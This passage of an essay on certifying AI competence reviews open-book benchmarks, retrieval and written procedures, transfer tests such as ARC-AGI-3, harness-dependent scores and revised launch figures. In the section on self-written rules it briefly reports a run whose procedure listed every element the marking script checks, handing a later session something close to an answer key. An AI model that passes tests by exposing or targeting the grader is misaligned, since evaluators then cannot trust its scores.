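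Recall could explain very little of this. But a grammar book contains translated example sentences as well as explanations of the grammar. Aycock, Stap and colleagues tested the two separately in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), and almost all the improvement came from the examples. A conventional translation model without the grammar book did about as well as a language model with it.

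The language models were therefore mostly matching new sentences to translated ones, which is closer to retrieval than to applying a rule of grammar. These models are now old, and a current one may well get more from the explanations. However, comparing only the scores with and without the book could not have shown whether any model was matching sentences or applying rules.

### CL-bench: documents that no model has read

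Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, built a much larger test called CL-bench. Experts prepared 500 documents or bundles of documents, called contexts, and wrote 1,899 tasks about them. To keep models from answering from memory, they invented material (such as the legal system of a fictional country), altered real material, or chose obscure or very recent sources. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours to prepare. The model receives the whole context, so it doesn't have to search for anything.

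With the contexts, GPT-5.1 solved 23.7 per cent of the tasks, the highest score among ten models, which averaged 17.2 per cent. *ContextGuard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9 per cent of a sample of 1,000 tasks without them. This nearly rules out recall as an explanation and shows that general skill alone solved few tasks. The model's success with the contexts came from retrieval, learning rules, or both.

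It is hard to determine what mixture of abilities these tests measure. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* describes the benchmark as a test of whether a model can absorb new knowledge and reason with it. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried to trace each of about 17,500 items, which it classed as specifications, to the task or the supplied text. It traced 95.5 per cent of them, and 71.6 per cent came from an explicit declaration. Another 0.4 per cent were impossible to derive. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in finding and obeying everything that the text explicitly requires, and a model could fail a task without misunderstanding any rule.

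The scoring may also make the results look worse than a human marker would. Each task has 16.6 yes-or-no requirements on average, and a response has to meet all of them. If a model met each requirement 92 per cent of the time, independently, it would solve about 25 per cent of the tasks, because 0.92^16.6 ≈ 0.25. Failures probably cluster, in which case a model that solved 25 per cent of the tasks would meet each requirement less than 92 per cent of the time. Requiring every detail to be right suits some professional work, such as a drug order with 16 details, but it is too harsh for a memo with one heading in the wrong format. Depending on the model, 33 to 46 per cent of failed responses included a formatting error.

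One task shows the difference between looking something up and applying it. The system is given the technical documentation of an invented drone company. An operator wants to send an urgent load of hazardous material in gusting wind and asks the system to use a nonexistent function that would bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, which only required looking through the documentation. But its safe alternative omitted the mandatory request for airspace clearance and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. The model met two of the four requirements.

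The same split appears in the failures overall. Dou and colleagues recorded whether each failed response had ignored relevant parts of the context or misused them, and many had done both. The better models were apparently better at finding the right passage, since GPT-5.1 ignored relevant context in 55 per cent of its failures and Doubao 1.6, one of the weakest models, in 66 per cent. But misuse was about equally common in all ten models, at 60 to 66 per cent of failures.

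CL-bench also shows that a domain name can be misleading, because models may do much better on some tasks within the domain than on others. Every model solved more than 29 per cent of the legal tasks that involve applying explicit provisions from something like a rulebook, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40 per cent. Every model did substantially worse on legal tasks that involve advising on a messy situation, weighing evidence and reaching a conclusion, with Qwen 3 Max scoring more than 25 points lower. A test built only from rulebook questions would overstate competence in law.

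Models did worst when the documents illustrated a rule without stating it, for example in a table of experimental results, or when the models had to reason about a simulated environment. GPT-5.1 solved 18.1 per cent of these tasks, compared with about 24 to 25 per cent in the other three categories.

All of these models are from 2025, and newer ones may do far better, though progress on this test has not been steady. GPT-5.2 scored 18.1 per cent, 5.6 points below its predecessor. A sequel, *CL-bench Life* (2026), uses everyday material, such as four months of bank statements in which the model must find the largest recurring waste of money. Letting a model try several times and counting any success raised scores, but the gains slowed sharply after eight attempts. Requiring success on every attempt, as a certification body should, lowered scores steeply.

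### SkillsBench: tasks with and without written procedures

Many companies now package instructions for AI systems as files that the harness can load when a task needs them. The industry calls these packages "skills", but they are written procedures, sometimes with scripts and templates, rather than general abilities. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), compares the difference between stored facts and such procedures to psychologists' distinction between knowing that and knowing how.

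In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the procedures help. The current version has 87 tasks in eight domains, and most of the tasks would take a human specialist one to four hours. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness three times on every task, with and without procedures. Contributors wrote the procedures independently of the tasks, and reviewers rejected any that gave away a particular answer. A script marks the result, and every check has to pass.

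The average pass rate rose from 33.9 per cent to 50.5 per cent. Every combination improved, by anything from 4.1 to 25.7 points.

| Domain | Gain from procedures | Change in pass rate | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 points | from 42.0% to 70.8% | 14 |
| Media production | 24.1 points | from 23.3% to 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 points | from 29.5% to 48.4% | 7 |
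| Industrial systems | 15.7 points | from 23.9% to 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance | 14.2 points | from 19.1% to 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 points | from 40.5% to 53.0% | 14 |
| Software | 11.6 points | from 37.6% to 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics | 9.7 points | from 45.7% to 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues also report a normalised gain, which is the share of the remaining failures that the procedures removed:

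g = (pass rate with procedures − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without)

The average was 25.5 per cent. Measuring the gain as a share of failures is useful because a system that already passes 90 per cent of the tasks can gain at most 10 points. By this measure, the gain was about 50 per cent in natural science and 31 per cent in media, although the raw gain in natural science was larger by less than five points.

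In one task, a system has to find which river gauging stations are at risk of flooding. Without help, systems improvised a threshold or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and they passed 1.9 per cent of the time. The pass rate rose to 68.5 per cent when they were given a procedure that named the distribution the US Geological Survey uses for flood frequency and gave the exact function calls. The procedure did not contain the answer, which depended on the streamflow data. Under the four definitions, the systems were applying a supplied rule to a new case, although they did not have to choose the distribution or the function calls themselves. Some procedures also include a finished script, so the system only has to recognise that the script fits the task and give it the right inputs.

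The 16.6-point gain doesn't estimate how much procedures would help with professional work in general. The reviewers rejected tasks on which the procedures made no measurable difference, so the benchmark can't show how common such tasks are. The procedures were also from the top quarter for quality, averaging 10.1 out of 12 against 6.2 for public ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control with equally long irrelevant text.

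Supplying a procedure lowered scores on 13 of the 87 tasks, even though a system is free to ignore it. Some procedures prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked, and others directed the system to software that it couldn't debug. Tasks with the longest documentation gained only 0.7 points on average, though there were only five of them. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, ran the same tasks on nine combinations of model and harness. On 32 of the tasks, the same procedures helped some combinations and hurt others.

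Supplying the procedures also changed which model scored higher. In the OpenHands harness, Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 41.1 per cent of tasks without procedures and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 33.8 per cent. With procedures, they passed 48.2 and 52.8 per cent respectively. A test without procedures would therefore have favoured the wrong model for an office that supplies them. Models can also be trained to use procedures better. *Think with Skills* (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to plan with procedures before starting work. Its pass rate on SkillsBench, with expert-written procedures available both before and after training, rose from 35.0 to 62.0 per cent. A certification body would want to know how closely the training tasks resembled the benchmark's.

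Newer models also benefit from supplied documents. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), procedures compiled from verified earlier runs raised GPT-6 Luna's pass rate on sets of related tasks in simulated apps from 50.3 to 72.8 per cent at its lowest reasoning effort, and Claude Haiku 5.5's from 87.1 to 98.0 per cent at its highest. In a test of business operations, systems did better at the lowest effort with procedures than at the highest effort without them. In another benchmark, raising the effort helped two of the three models more than the procedures did.

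### Rules that the system writes for itself

The library would matter less if a model could write its own procedures. Li and colleagues tested this by having a system write procedures for a task without solving it, then giving them to a fresh session of the same system. On all three combinations they tried, the system scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than it did with no procedures. Jiang and colleagues quote a loss of 1.3 points, but that figure comes from an earlier version of the benchmark.

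Li and colleagues looked through 12 of these runs to find out why. Often the second session never opened the procedures. When it did, it could repeat a mistake in them. In a task about a 3D scan, the self-written procedure included a false warning that the measurements were in millimetres. Both runs that used it followed the warning and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. In the clearest success, the first session had written its procedure inside the test environment and listed every element that the marking script would check, so the second session received something close to an answer key.

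A system may do better when it writes rules from an authoritative document. *From Context to Skills* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Ctx2Skill, a method that does this for the contexts in CL-bench. One instance of a model writes questions about the context, with marking criteria, a second tries to answer them, and a third marks the answers. When answers fail, two more instances diagnose what was missing and write it into a short file of rules. When answers succeed, another pair makes the questioner more demanding. After several rounds the questions tend to become extreme, and rules written to handle them can worsen answers to other questions. The method therefore compares all the earlier versions of the rules and keeps the one that does best on a mixture of the hardest and easiest questions.

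With these rules, GPT-5.1's score on CL-bench rose from 21.1 to 25.8 per cent, GPT-5.2's from 18.2 to 21.4 and GPT-4.1's from 11.1 to 16.5. GPT-5.1 started lower here than in the original study, so its improved score is only about two points above the best one published with the benchmark. But the rules came entirely from the context and what the model already knew, so the gain shows that the models had been missing or misapplying things they could find by studying the document for longer. It doesn't show that they understood the document correctly, because a marker built from the same kind of model may misread it in the same way.

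*Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test of whether such rules carry over. GPT-5.4 wrote procedures from its records of some tasks and was then tested on other tasks. In enterprise support work, the best variant raised the pass rate by 3.8 points from 48.9 per cent. In investment banking, law and consulting, it raised the rate by 1.6 points from 26.6 per cent. The method was deliberately simple, with one fixed instruction and no later revision, so a better one may gain more. But the gains are small for a system that had seen many examples of the same kind of work.

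### Searching a large library

SkillsBench supplies the right procedures with the task. A real company may have thousands of procedures, some obsolete and many nearly identical, and the system has to find the right one.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSeek*, tested how this search affects performance. They ran Qwen3.5-397B on 89 SkillsBench tasks, giving partial credit for partly correct work. With no procedures, the average score was 35.2 per cent. When the system could search a curated pool of 192 procedures, it scored between 39.7 and 48.0 per cent, depending on which of five search methods it used. With a pool of 34,000 from public marketplaces, it scored between 40.9 and 44.2 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences between search methods may be chance, but every method beat having no procedures, even with the larger pool. Keyword search did about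 as well as having a model conduct the search. Loading all 192 procedures into the prompt, to avoid searching, didn't improve the score and used 59 per cent more tokens (the units of text that developers charge for).

Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, lost more from having to search. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which it passed 51.2 per cent of tasks with curated procedures and 40.1 per cent when it had to search a pool of 34,000 procedures. Its pass rate rose to 48.2 per cent when the system put extra effort into searching the pool and rewriting what it found for each task.

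Near-duplicates make searching much harder. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) reports that when a search tool chose among procedures on random subjects, its first choice was right 97.7 per cent of the time with five procedures and 84.1 per cent with 100. When the other procedures were similar to the right one, those figures fell to 70.5 and 53.4 per cent. A relevant procedure may also not be the best one available. Cheng and colleagues compared several published procedures for the same task, and in 23 per cent of cases a lower-ranked one worked better than the search tool's first choice. A buyer with ten versions of the same expenses policy can't expect the score that a system got with one copy.

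### The reactor operator exam

Developers can also put a library's contents into the model by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a narrower set of examples. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* compares this with retrieval. The researchers used Gemma 4 31B, an open model that runs on one workstation, because many nuclear utilities cannot send plant documents to an outside company. They tested it on 14 past US Nuclear Regulatory Commission exams in reactor fundamentals, which have a pass mark of 80 per cent with no rounding up.

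For retrieval, the system searched seven volumes of handbooks that the Commission recommends to candidates. For fine-tuning, the researchers used 3,577 questions from the Commission's own question bank, with step-by-step explanations written by a stronger model. The table gives the results with the handbooks cut into passages of equal length.

| | Without handbooks | With handbooks |
|---|---|---|
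| Original model | 51.9%, passed 0 of 14 papers | 62.3%, passed 0 of 14 papers |
| Fine-tuned model | 75.6%, passed 4 of 14 papers | 79.8%, passed 8 of 14 papers |

Fine-tuning alone added about 24 points and the handbooks alone about 10, but together they added only 28. Presumably the model had already learned some of the handbooks' content from the questions.

The handbooks explain principles and don't list exam answers, so the 10 points probably came largely from applying what the system had looked up. The gain from fine-tuning is harder to classify. Examiners take 40 of the 50 questions on each paper straight from the bank. The researchers removed every training question whose wording matched one in the test, so the model could not recite those answers. But examiners make another five questions by modifying ones from the bank, and the originals stayed in the training set. A model that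 has practised on thousands of questions from the same source may have learned the examiners' habits along with the physics.

Fine-tuning also changed which way of splitting the handbooks worked best. The system did slightly better with handbooks split at section headings before fine-tuning, and with handbooks split into passages of equal length afterwards. The differences were only about two points, so they may not recur, but a certification body could not assume that a search tool tuned for one version of a model suits the next.

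Passing 8 of 14 papers is the result one would expect from a candidate whose true ability is right at the pass mark, who would not be a safe choice for a control room. The papers also leave out the regulations, technical specifications and emergency procedures of particular plants, which human operators face in a separate exam. A system would probably depend more on its library in that exam, because those rules differ between plants.

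### Does open-book competence count?

Defenders of open-book testing can point out that professionals routinely look things up. An accountant who relied on memory for this year's tax thresholds would be worse at the job than one who checked. If a system will always have documents when it works, testing it without them examines a system that nobody will use. Retrieval also makes supervision easier, because the system can cite the page it used and a reviewer can check it quickly. For a certificate covering one stated use, such as answering staff questions about a pension scheme's rules, it hardly matters that the system couldn't answer without the documents.

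This is convincing up to a point, but the competence then belongs to the system together with its library, so a buyer who swaps in other documents needs new test results. Libraries also contain mistakes. In the 3D scan task, the experts' procedure contradicted the self-written one about the units, and Li and colleagues later changed the marking script to accept either reading. Someone has to decide which document is right, because a system that treats its documents as correct will not.

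Document libraries also change, as when a new tax law replaces half the rules or an editor tidies up the manual. Even tidying may affect performance. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) reports that, on 40 tasks, a small model succeeded 26.7 per cent of the time with no procedure, 42.5 per cent with the original procedure and 29.2 per cent with a structured rewrite of it. The margins of error overlap, so the rewrite may have done no harm, but a certification body couldn't assume that a reworded manual was equivalent to the one it had tested. After an edit, it could rerun the questions that depend on the changed pages, plus a random sample of the others.

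A body could also alter the library on purpose. If it changes the reporting limit in a copy of the insurer's manual from 14 days to 9, a system that relies on the manual will change its answers, and a system that relies on memory will still apply the old limit. This is an easy way to find out whether a system would keep up with new law.

The more serious difficulty comes when the library has no answer. A good pensions adviser who can't find a rule will notice the gap, reason from the scheme's purpose, and refer the case to someone else if the stakes are high. CL-bench can't test this, because every context contains what its tasks need and a refusal always counts as a failure. The two-by-two test needs another group of questions that the manual doesn't settle. If a system confidently cites the most closely related paragraph for most of them, its 90 per cent score on the other questions would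 make it more dangerous, because staff would have learned to trust it.

Testers should also check whether the system consults the supplied documents without a reminder. *MedSkill-E²* (2026) has a suitable design for medical work, with nine models, two harnesses and 154 tasks. Each system does every task without the written procedure, with it available but no prompting, with a general reminder to use it, and with more detailed support. A system that follows a sepsis protocol only after a reminder may be useful on a ward where someone always gives one, but its certificate would have to state that condition.

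To assess a claim of competence in several domains, the body would need a library for each one. It could not assume that libraries help equally in every domain, since the gain in SkillsBench was three times as large in natural science as in mathematics. Where nobody has supplied a library, the system has only recall and general skill, and the closest evidence is its score without the documents. In SkillsBench, that score averaged 33.9 per cent, and the best combination reached 51.5 per cent.

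## Altered questions and unfamiliar environments

Written procedures help a system only with work that someone has already described. For other work, the system has to apply what it learned on one task to another, which psychologists call transfer. Transfer is near if the new task differs only a little from the ones the system has learned, and far if it differs a lot.

Around 1900, many schools taught Latin and mathematics in the belief that they strengthened the whole mind. The psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this idea in 1901 by training people to estimate the areas of rectangles and then changing the sizes and shapes. The practice helped much less with the new figures. They concluded that learning one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements. By this account, learning long division would help a bookkeeper split a restaurant bill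 but not play chess.

Later researchers disagreed about how often far transfer happens, partly because they defined "far" differently. In *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (2002), the psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci proposed six dimensions along which the context of a task can change. The table applies them to a pharmacist who has learned from classroom exercises to spot dangerous drug combinations.

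| Dimension | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | A different blood-pressure drug | A prescription for a dog |
| Physical setting | Another classroom | A crowded shop |
| Time | The next day | Five years later |
| Purpose | Another exercise | A patient who will take the pills |
| Social setting | Working alone again | A doctor on the phone who insists on the dose |
| Form | Another written question | A customer describing "the little white ones" |

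Barnett and Ceci also asked whether the learner has to recognise that a skill applies. A pharmacist has to do this at work, but an exercise headed "drug interactions" doesn't test it, because the heading shows which skill to use.

These distances are hard to measure for an AI model, because they depend on what it has learned, and outsiders rarely know what was in its training data. A prescription for a dog is unfamiliar to most pharmacists, but a model may have been trained on several veterinary textbooks. It might also have been trained on very few recordings of confused customers.

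### Changing a known question

The simplest test of near transfer changes a detail of a known question that should not affect its difficulty. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this to GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems. They turned 100 problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Many small open models lost a few percentage points. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, scored about 95 per cent on both the original and the altered problems.

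Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores much more. In one problem a boy picks kiwis on three days, and the text mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. With remarks like this added, GPT-4o scored about 63 per cent and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, about 77. Children might make the same mistake, since school problems rarely contain irrelevant facts, but a pharmacist's or a lawyer's files contain many.

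Bedi and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the right option in multiple-choice medical questions with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was the correct choice. All six models they tested did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by about nine percentage points, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell by 38, from roughly 80 per cent to just over 40.

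A model with the relevant medical knowledge should be able to reject four wrong options. If it does badly, it may have been picking the right one because it looked familiar. But the alteration may also make the question harder, because the candidate has to rule out every other option instead of finding one that is clearly right. Doctors would need to take both versions to show how much of the drop is due to the format. The sample is also small, so DeepSeek-R1's nine-point drop is a net loss of six questions.

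All of these models are now old, so their drops are weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. New names and numbers already had little effect on the best model in 2024, and the two reasoning models in the medical tests, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least, so current models probably lose less. But the drop has to be measured on the system being certified. A certification body can do this with little effort by rewriting a few hundred of its own exam questions and giving the system both versions. It should give more weight to the altered score, which better indicates how the system will handle a patient whose case isn't in a textbook.

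Developers can also turn far transfer into near transfer by training on huge numbers of similar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, thinks this happened to its first two benchmarks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The puzzles were all different, but a developer can have a model generate more of them, check the solutions automatically and train on the results. As evidence, the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched numbers to colours exactly as the ARC puzzles do, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

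### Games without instructions

The foundation's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, but has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning. Models are told only that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win. The designers left out words, numbers and recognisable pictures, so knowledge of the world shouldn't help.

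The designers also tried to make the games different. If a single program could solve two games and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, they took this as a sign that the games were too alike. This test gives a way to measure Thorndike and Woodworth's shared elements by computer.

The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 sealed, 55 for testing models that run on their developers' own computers and 55 for a competition. The sealed games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different. The foundation doesn't count public scores as progress, and to make the point it released a program that gets 100 per cent on the public games by replaying moves that people made.

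The scoring rewards players who learn in few moves. For each level,

level score = (actions a person needed / actions the system needed)²

If a person needed 10 actions and the system took 20, the system gets 25 per cent for that level. The foundation stops a run at five times the human count, when the level is worth 4 per cent. Thinking doesn't count as an action. Each level is weighted by its number, so in a game with five levels, a system that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent.

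At launch, the human baseline in the formula was the second-best of about ten first-time players. In April 2026 the foundation replaced this with the median player among those who finished the level, and let a system earn up to 115 per cent on one level to offset a weak score on another. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that luck had affected scores under the old baseline, since an unlucky early choice in one game could put the minimum number of actions out of reach. The change raised scores by about half a point.

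The foundation's claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game finished it. In the published data for the 25 public games, people won 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. Two of the 14 people who tried the game BP35 finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public set. A system that scores 100 per cent is therefore doing much better than an ordinary person, who would often have given up.

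When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, no frontier model reached 1 per cent. The best official score in the ARC Prize Foundation's report was 0.5 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. By July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 per cent.

### A harness that worked on one game and not another

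The foundation invited researchers to build harnesses for the games. A team at Duke University wrote one that let a model run code to search its own record of past moves. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a version of the game TR87 with this harness and 0 per cent without it. The model scored 0 per cent on BP35 with or without the harness.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes TR87 as a known environment and BP35 as an unfamiliar one. The foundation also concluded that good results on seen games do not carry over to unseen ones. The foundation's account doesn't quite fit, because the team built the harness using three other games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, and had no access to the rest of the public set at the time, so the harness apparently did transfer to TR87. It may have suited only some kinds of game, and BP35 was hard for people too. Either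 way, a buyer who had seen only the 97.1 per cent on TR87 would have had no warning of the zero on BP35.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra twice on the sealed games and reported both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on 3 September 2026, the day the model came out.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
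| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At these settings, a run cost about $26,000 to $48,000 in the standard harness and about $17,000 to $19,000 in the adapter.

The standard harness is the same for every model. After each move, the model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write down. The provider adapter uses features of OpenAI's service to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves, and condenses long histories into a summary.

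OpenAI had criticised the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol was working out each game again after every move because the harness discarded its earlier reasoning. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold at most about 42 grids. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and switched on summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

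The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3 per cent with Opus 5's 30.2 per cent. The comparison isn't sound because Sol's figure comes from the public games, which are easier than the sealed games used for official scores. Sol's official score was 7.8 per cent.

Astra's score of 62.7 per cent reflects both how many levels it finished and how many actions it took, so it isn't the share of games it won. A system that finished every level but took about 26 per cent more actions than the median person would get the same score, because (1/1.26)² is about 0.63. So would one that matched people on some levels and never finished the others. Unfinished levels probably lowered Astra's score in the standard harness a good deal. The foundation counted 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved in both harnesses. With 55 games and at least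 five settings, there were at least 275 combinations, so in about 40 per cent of them or more, Astra failed to finish the game in at least one harness. Given the adapter's scores, that was nearly always the standard harness.

People who prefer the standard figure can argue that it puts every model under the same conditions. A common harness doesn't reward the developer with the best support software, and people need no special equipment to play the games. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the figure also allows a fair comparison with earlier models. News coverage, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent in the adapter with Sol's 7.8 in the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 in the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement on Sol.

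The argument for the adapter is that it is closer to what customers use, since OpenAI turns on the same settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. A person playing the games also remembers their reasoning between moves. Chollet accepted much of this in July. He objected to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but not to general settings available to every customer, provided testers report the settings and the cost.

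Each figure is a score for the model and its surrounding software together, and the adapter result seems the better guide for a buyer whose own software preserves the model's reasoning. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. A hospital that connected Astra to its records through an older interface might get performance closer to the lower figure without knowing why. The foundation now publishes both results for each model, clearly labelled, and a certificate should do the same.

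Harnesses by other companies can make as much difference. TNW reports that Nvidia built one with which Opus 5 cleared every level.

### Revised figures

OpenAI changed its announcement of Astra several times. According to TNW, the draft journalists received before the launch gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 per cent, and the live version gave 99.99 per cent. The lower number matches the foundation's result for the adapter at maximum effort, so OpenAI probably switched to the highest-scoring setting. The difference is trivial here because every setting scored at least 96.7 per cent with the adapter.

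Emily Forlini of Fortune compared saved copies of the page and found changes to five other metrics. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2 per cent to 2 and back to 4.2. The FrontierMath score of a competitor, Claude Fable 5.1, went from 87.8 per cent to 78 and then to 83. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the newer version of ExploitBench went from 5.5 per cent to 11.5. The higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell, and OpenAI was considering restoring the lower one. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that figures often change in the last hours before a launch and suggested that companies state what they changed.

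### Why the foundation doesn't call it general intelligence

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the launch that he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, or AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Greg Kamradt, who wrote the foundation's report on the model, called Astra the best the foundation had ever tested. In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. It wrote down the rules of each unfamiliar game as short logical statements and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play.

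But the foundation declined to call Astra AGI, and had warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. A set of games can test only one kind of skill. The games also follow fixed rules, have a definite end and don't change while the player thinks. Real workplaces don't reliably have any of these features.

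Developers have also had the format and the 25 public games since March, so they could have trained their models on generated games, as the foundation suspects they did with its earlier puzzles.

### Controlling robots

Anthropic made a different claim about far transfer when it released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic as reporting better control of physical robots, "even for robotics tasks on which it has never explicitly been trained". Anthropic also showed a video of robots solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, against 29.8 for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6 for Fable 5.1.

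Anthropic's wording doesn't rule out that Fable 5.2 trained on other robotics tasks, in which case the tested task may be fairly similar to those it practiced. The word "explicitly" also leaves open how much the model learned from robot code, manuals and simulator files in its general training data. The score more than doubled from one version to the next, which could reflect a broader ability or a lot of practice on similar tasks.

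*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) describes a test of language-model agents on 42 robot tasks. For each movement, the agent gives six joint positions and a gripper command for each of two arms, or 14 numbers. Some tasks mix the familiar with the unfamiliar. In one, the robot plays tic-tac-toe, a game any model knows, and the difficulty is in holding still during the opponent's turn and placing the pieces. The simulation pauses while the agent reasons, but a real robot with the same control rate would need 25 commands a second and would miss 250 during ten seconds of reasoning. The test layouts are public, with 50 for each task under each of three settings, or 6,300 in all.

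If Anthropic followed the same procedure, the score supports the claim that Fable 5.2 can work out how to move a simulated robot when it has time to think. It is weaker evidence about real robots. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, reported in @IT's *AIがロボット犬を自律操作* (2026), Opus 4.7 connected to a robot dog's sensors and wrote the control programs while people did little more than approve its commands, but it struggled to push a beach ball accurately back to the starting point.

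To verify the claim, Anthropic would have to disclose what robotics material it trained Fable 5.2 on. An outside group could then design new tasks that differ from that material by known amounts, for example with a different gripper, an unfamiliar object or reversed controls, and see how quickly the success rate falls. It should run some of them on real robots in real time. *RoboDojo* (2026) includes a standardised test on real robots, which its developers repeated three times with each of three specialist robot models to see how stable the results were. A few videos of successes can't replace these tests, because viewers don't know how many attempts failed.

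### From games to a profession

The best argument for taking the games seriously is that certifying a model in untested fields requires evidence of fast learning, which the games measure directly. A pharmacist, for example, sometimes has to deal with a drug or a rule that didn't exist last month. Models that passed bar and medical exams were scoring below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in early 2026, so the games were testing something that the exams had missed and that a human candidate almost certainly has to some degree.

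The designers chose games that untrained members of the public could solve, so success on them can't distinguish a pharmacist from anyone else. People who are good at such games still need years of training to become pharmacists, which suggests that learning the games quickly wouldn't make an AI system competent in pharmacy. The contrary view resembles the old belief that studying Latin improved reasoning in other subjects.

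The games also reward trial and error, which professionals often can't use. A player can press a key to see what happens and at worst lose the level, but a pharmacist can't find out whether two drugs interact by giving them to a customer. Professionals should often ask someone or refuse, and the games allow neither.

Astra's score on the games was eight times Sol's in the same harness, but TNW reports that the two models tied at 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Astra gained about 80 Elo points on long pieces of knowledge work and lost about as many on a benchmark weighted by economic value. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons, and on the usual scale a model rated 80 points lower loses about 61 per cent of them. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra, which would have been the most direct comparison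 with professionals. Two models are too few to establish how well any benchmark predicts another, but they do show that a large gain on unfamiliar games need not come with a similar gain on work tasks.

A certification body could apply the games' method to a professional setting. For pharmacy, it might simulate a dispensary in an invented country, with unfamiliar drug names, a stock system that rejects some orders without explanation and a few undocumented local rules. Looking things up and asking colleagues would carry little penalty, but experimenting on a patient would mean failing the test. Practising pharmacists and members of the public should both try it first. If the public did as well as the pharmacists, the test, like the games, would not depend on professional skill.

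## Predicting performance in one domain from tests in others

Building a simulated workplace for every profession would take years, so a certification body would prefer to test a system in a few fields and infer how it would do in the rest. Psychologists have long made a similar inference about people. Someone who does well on a vocabulary test also tends to do well on arithmetic, shape puzzles and almost any other mental test. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that all such tests draw on one general ability, which he called *g*.

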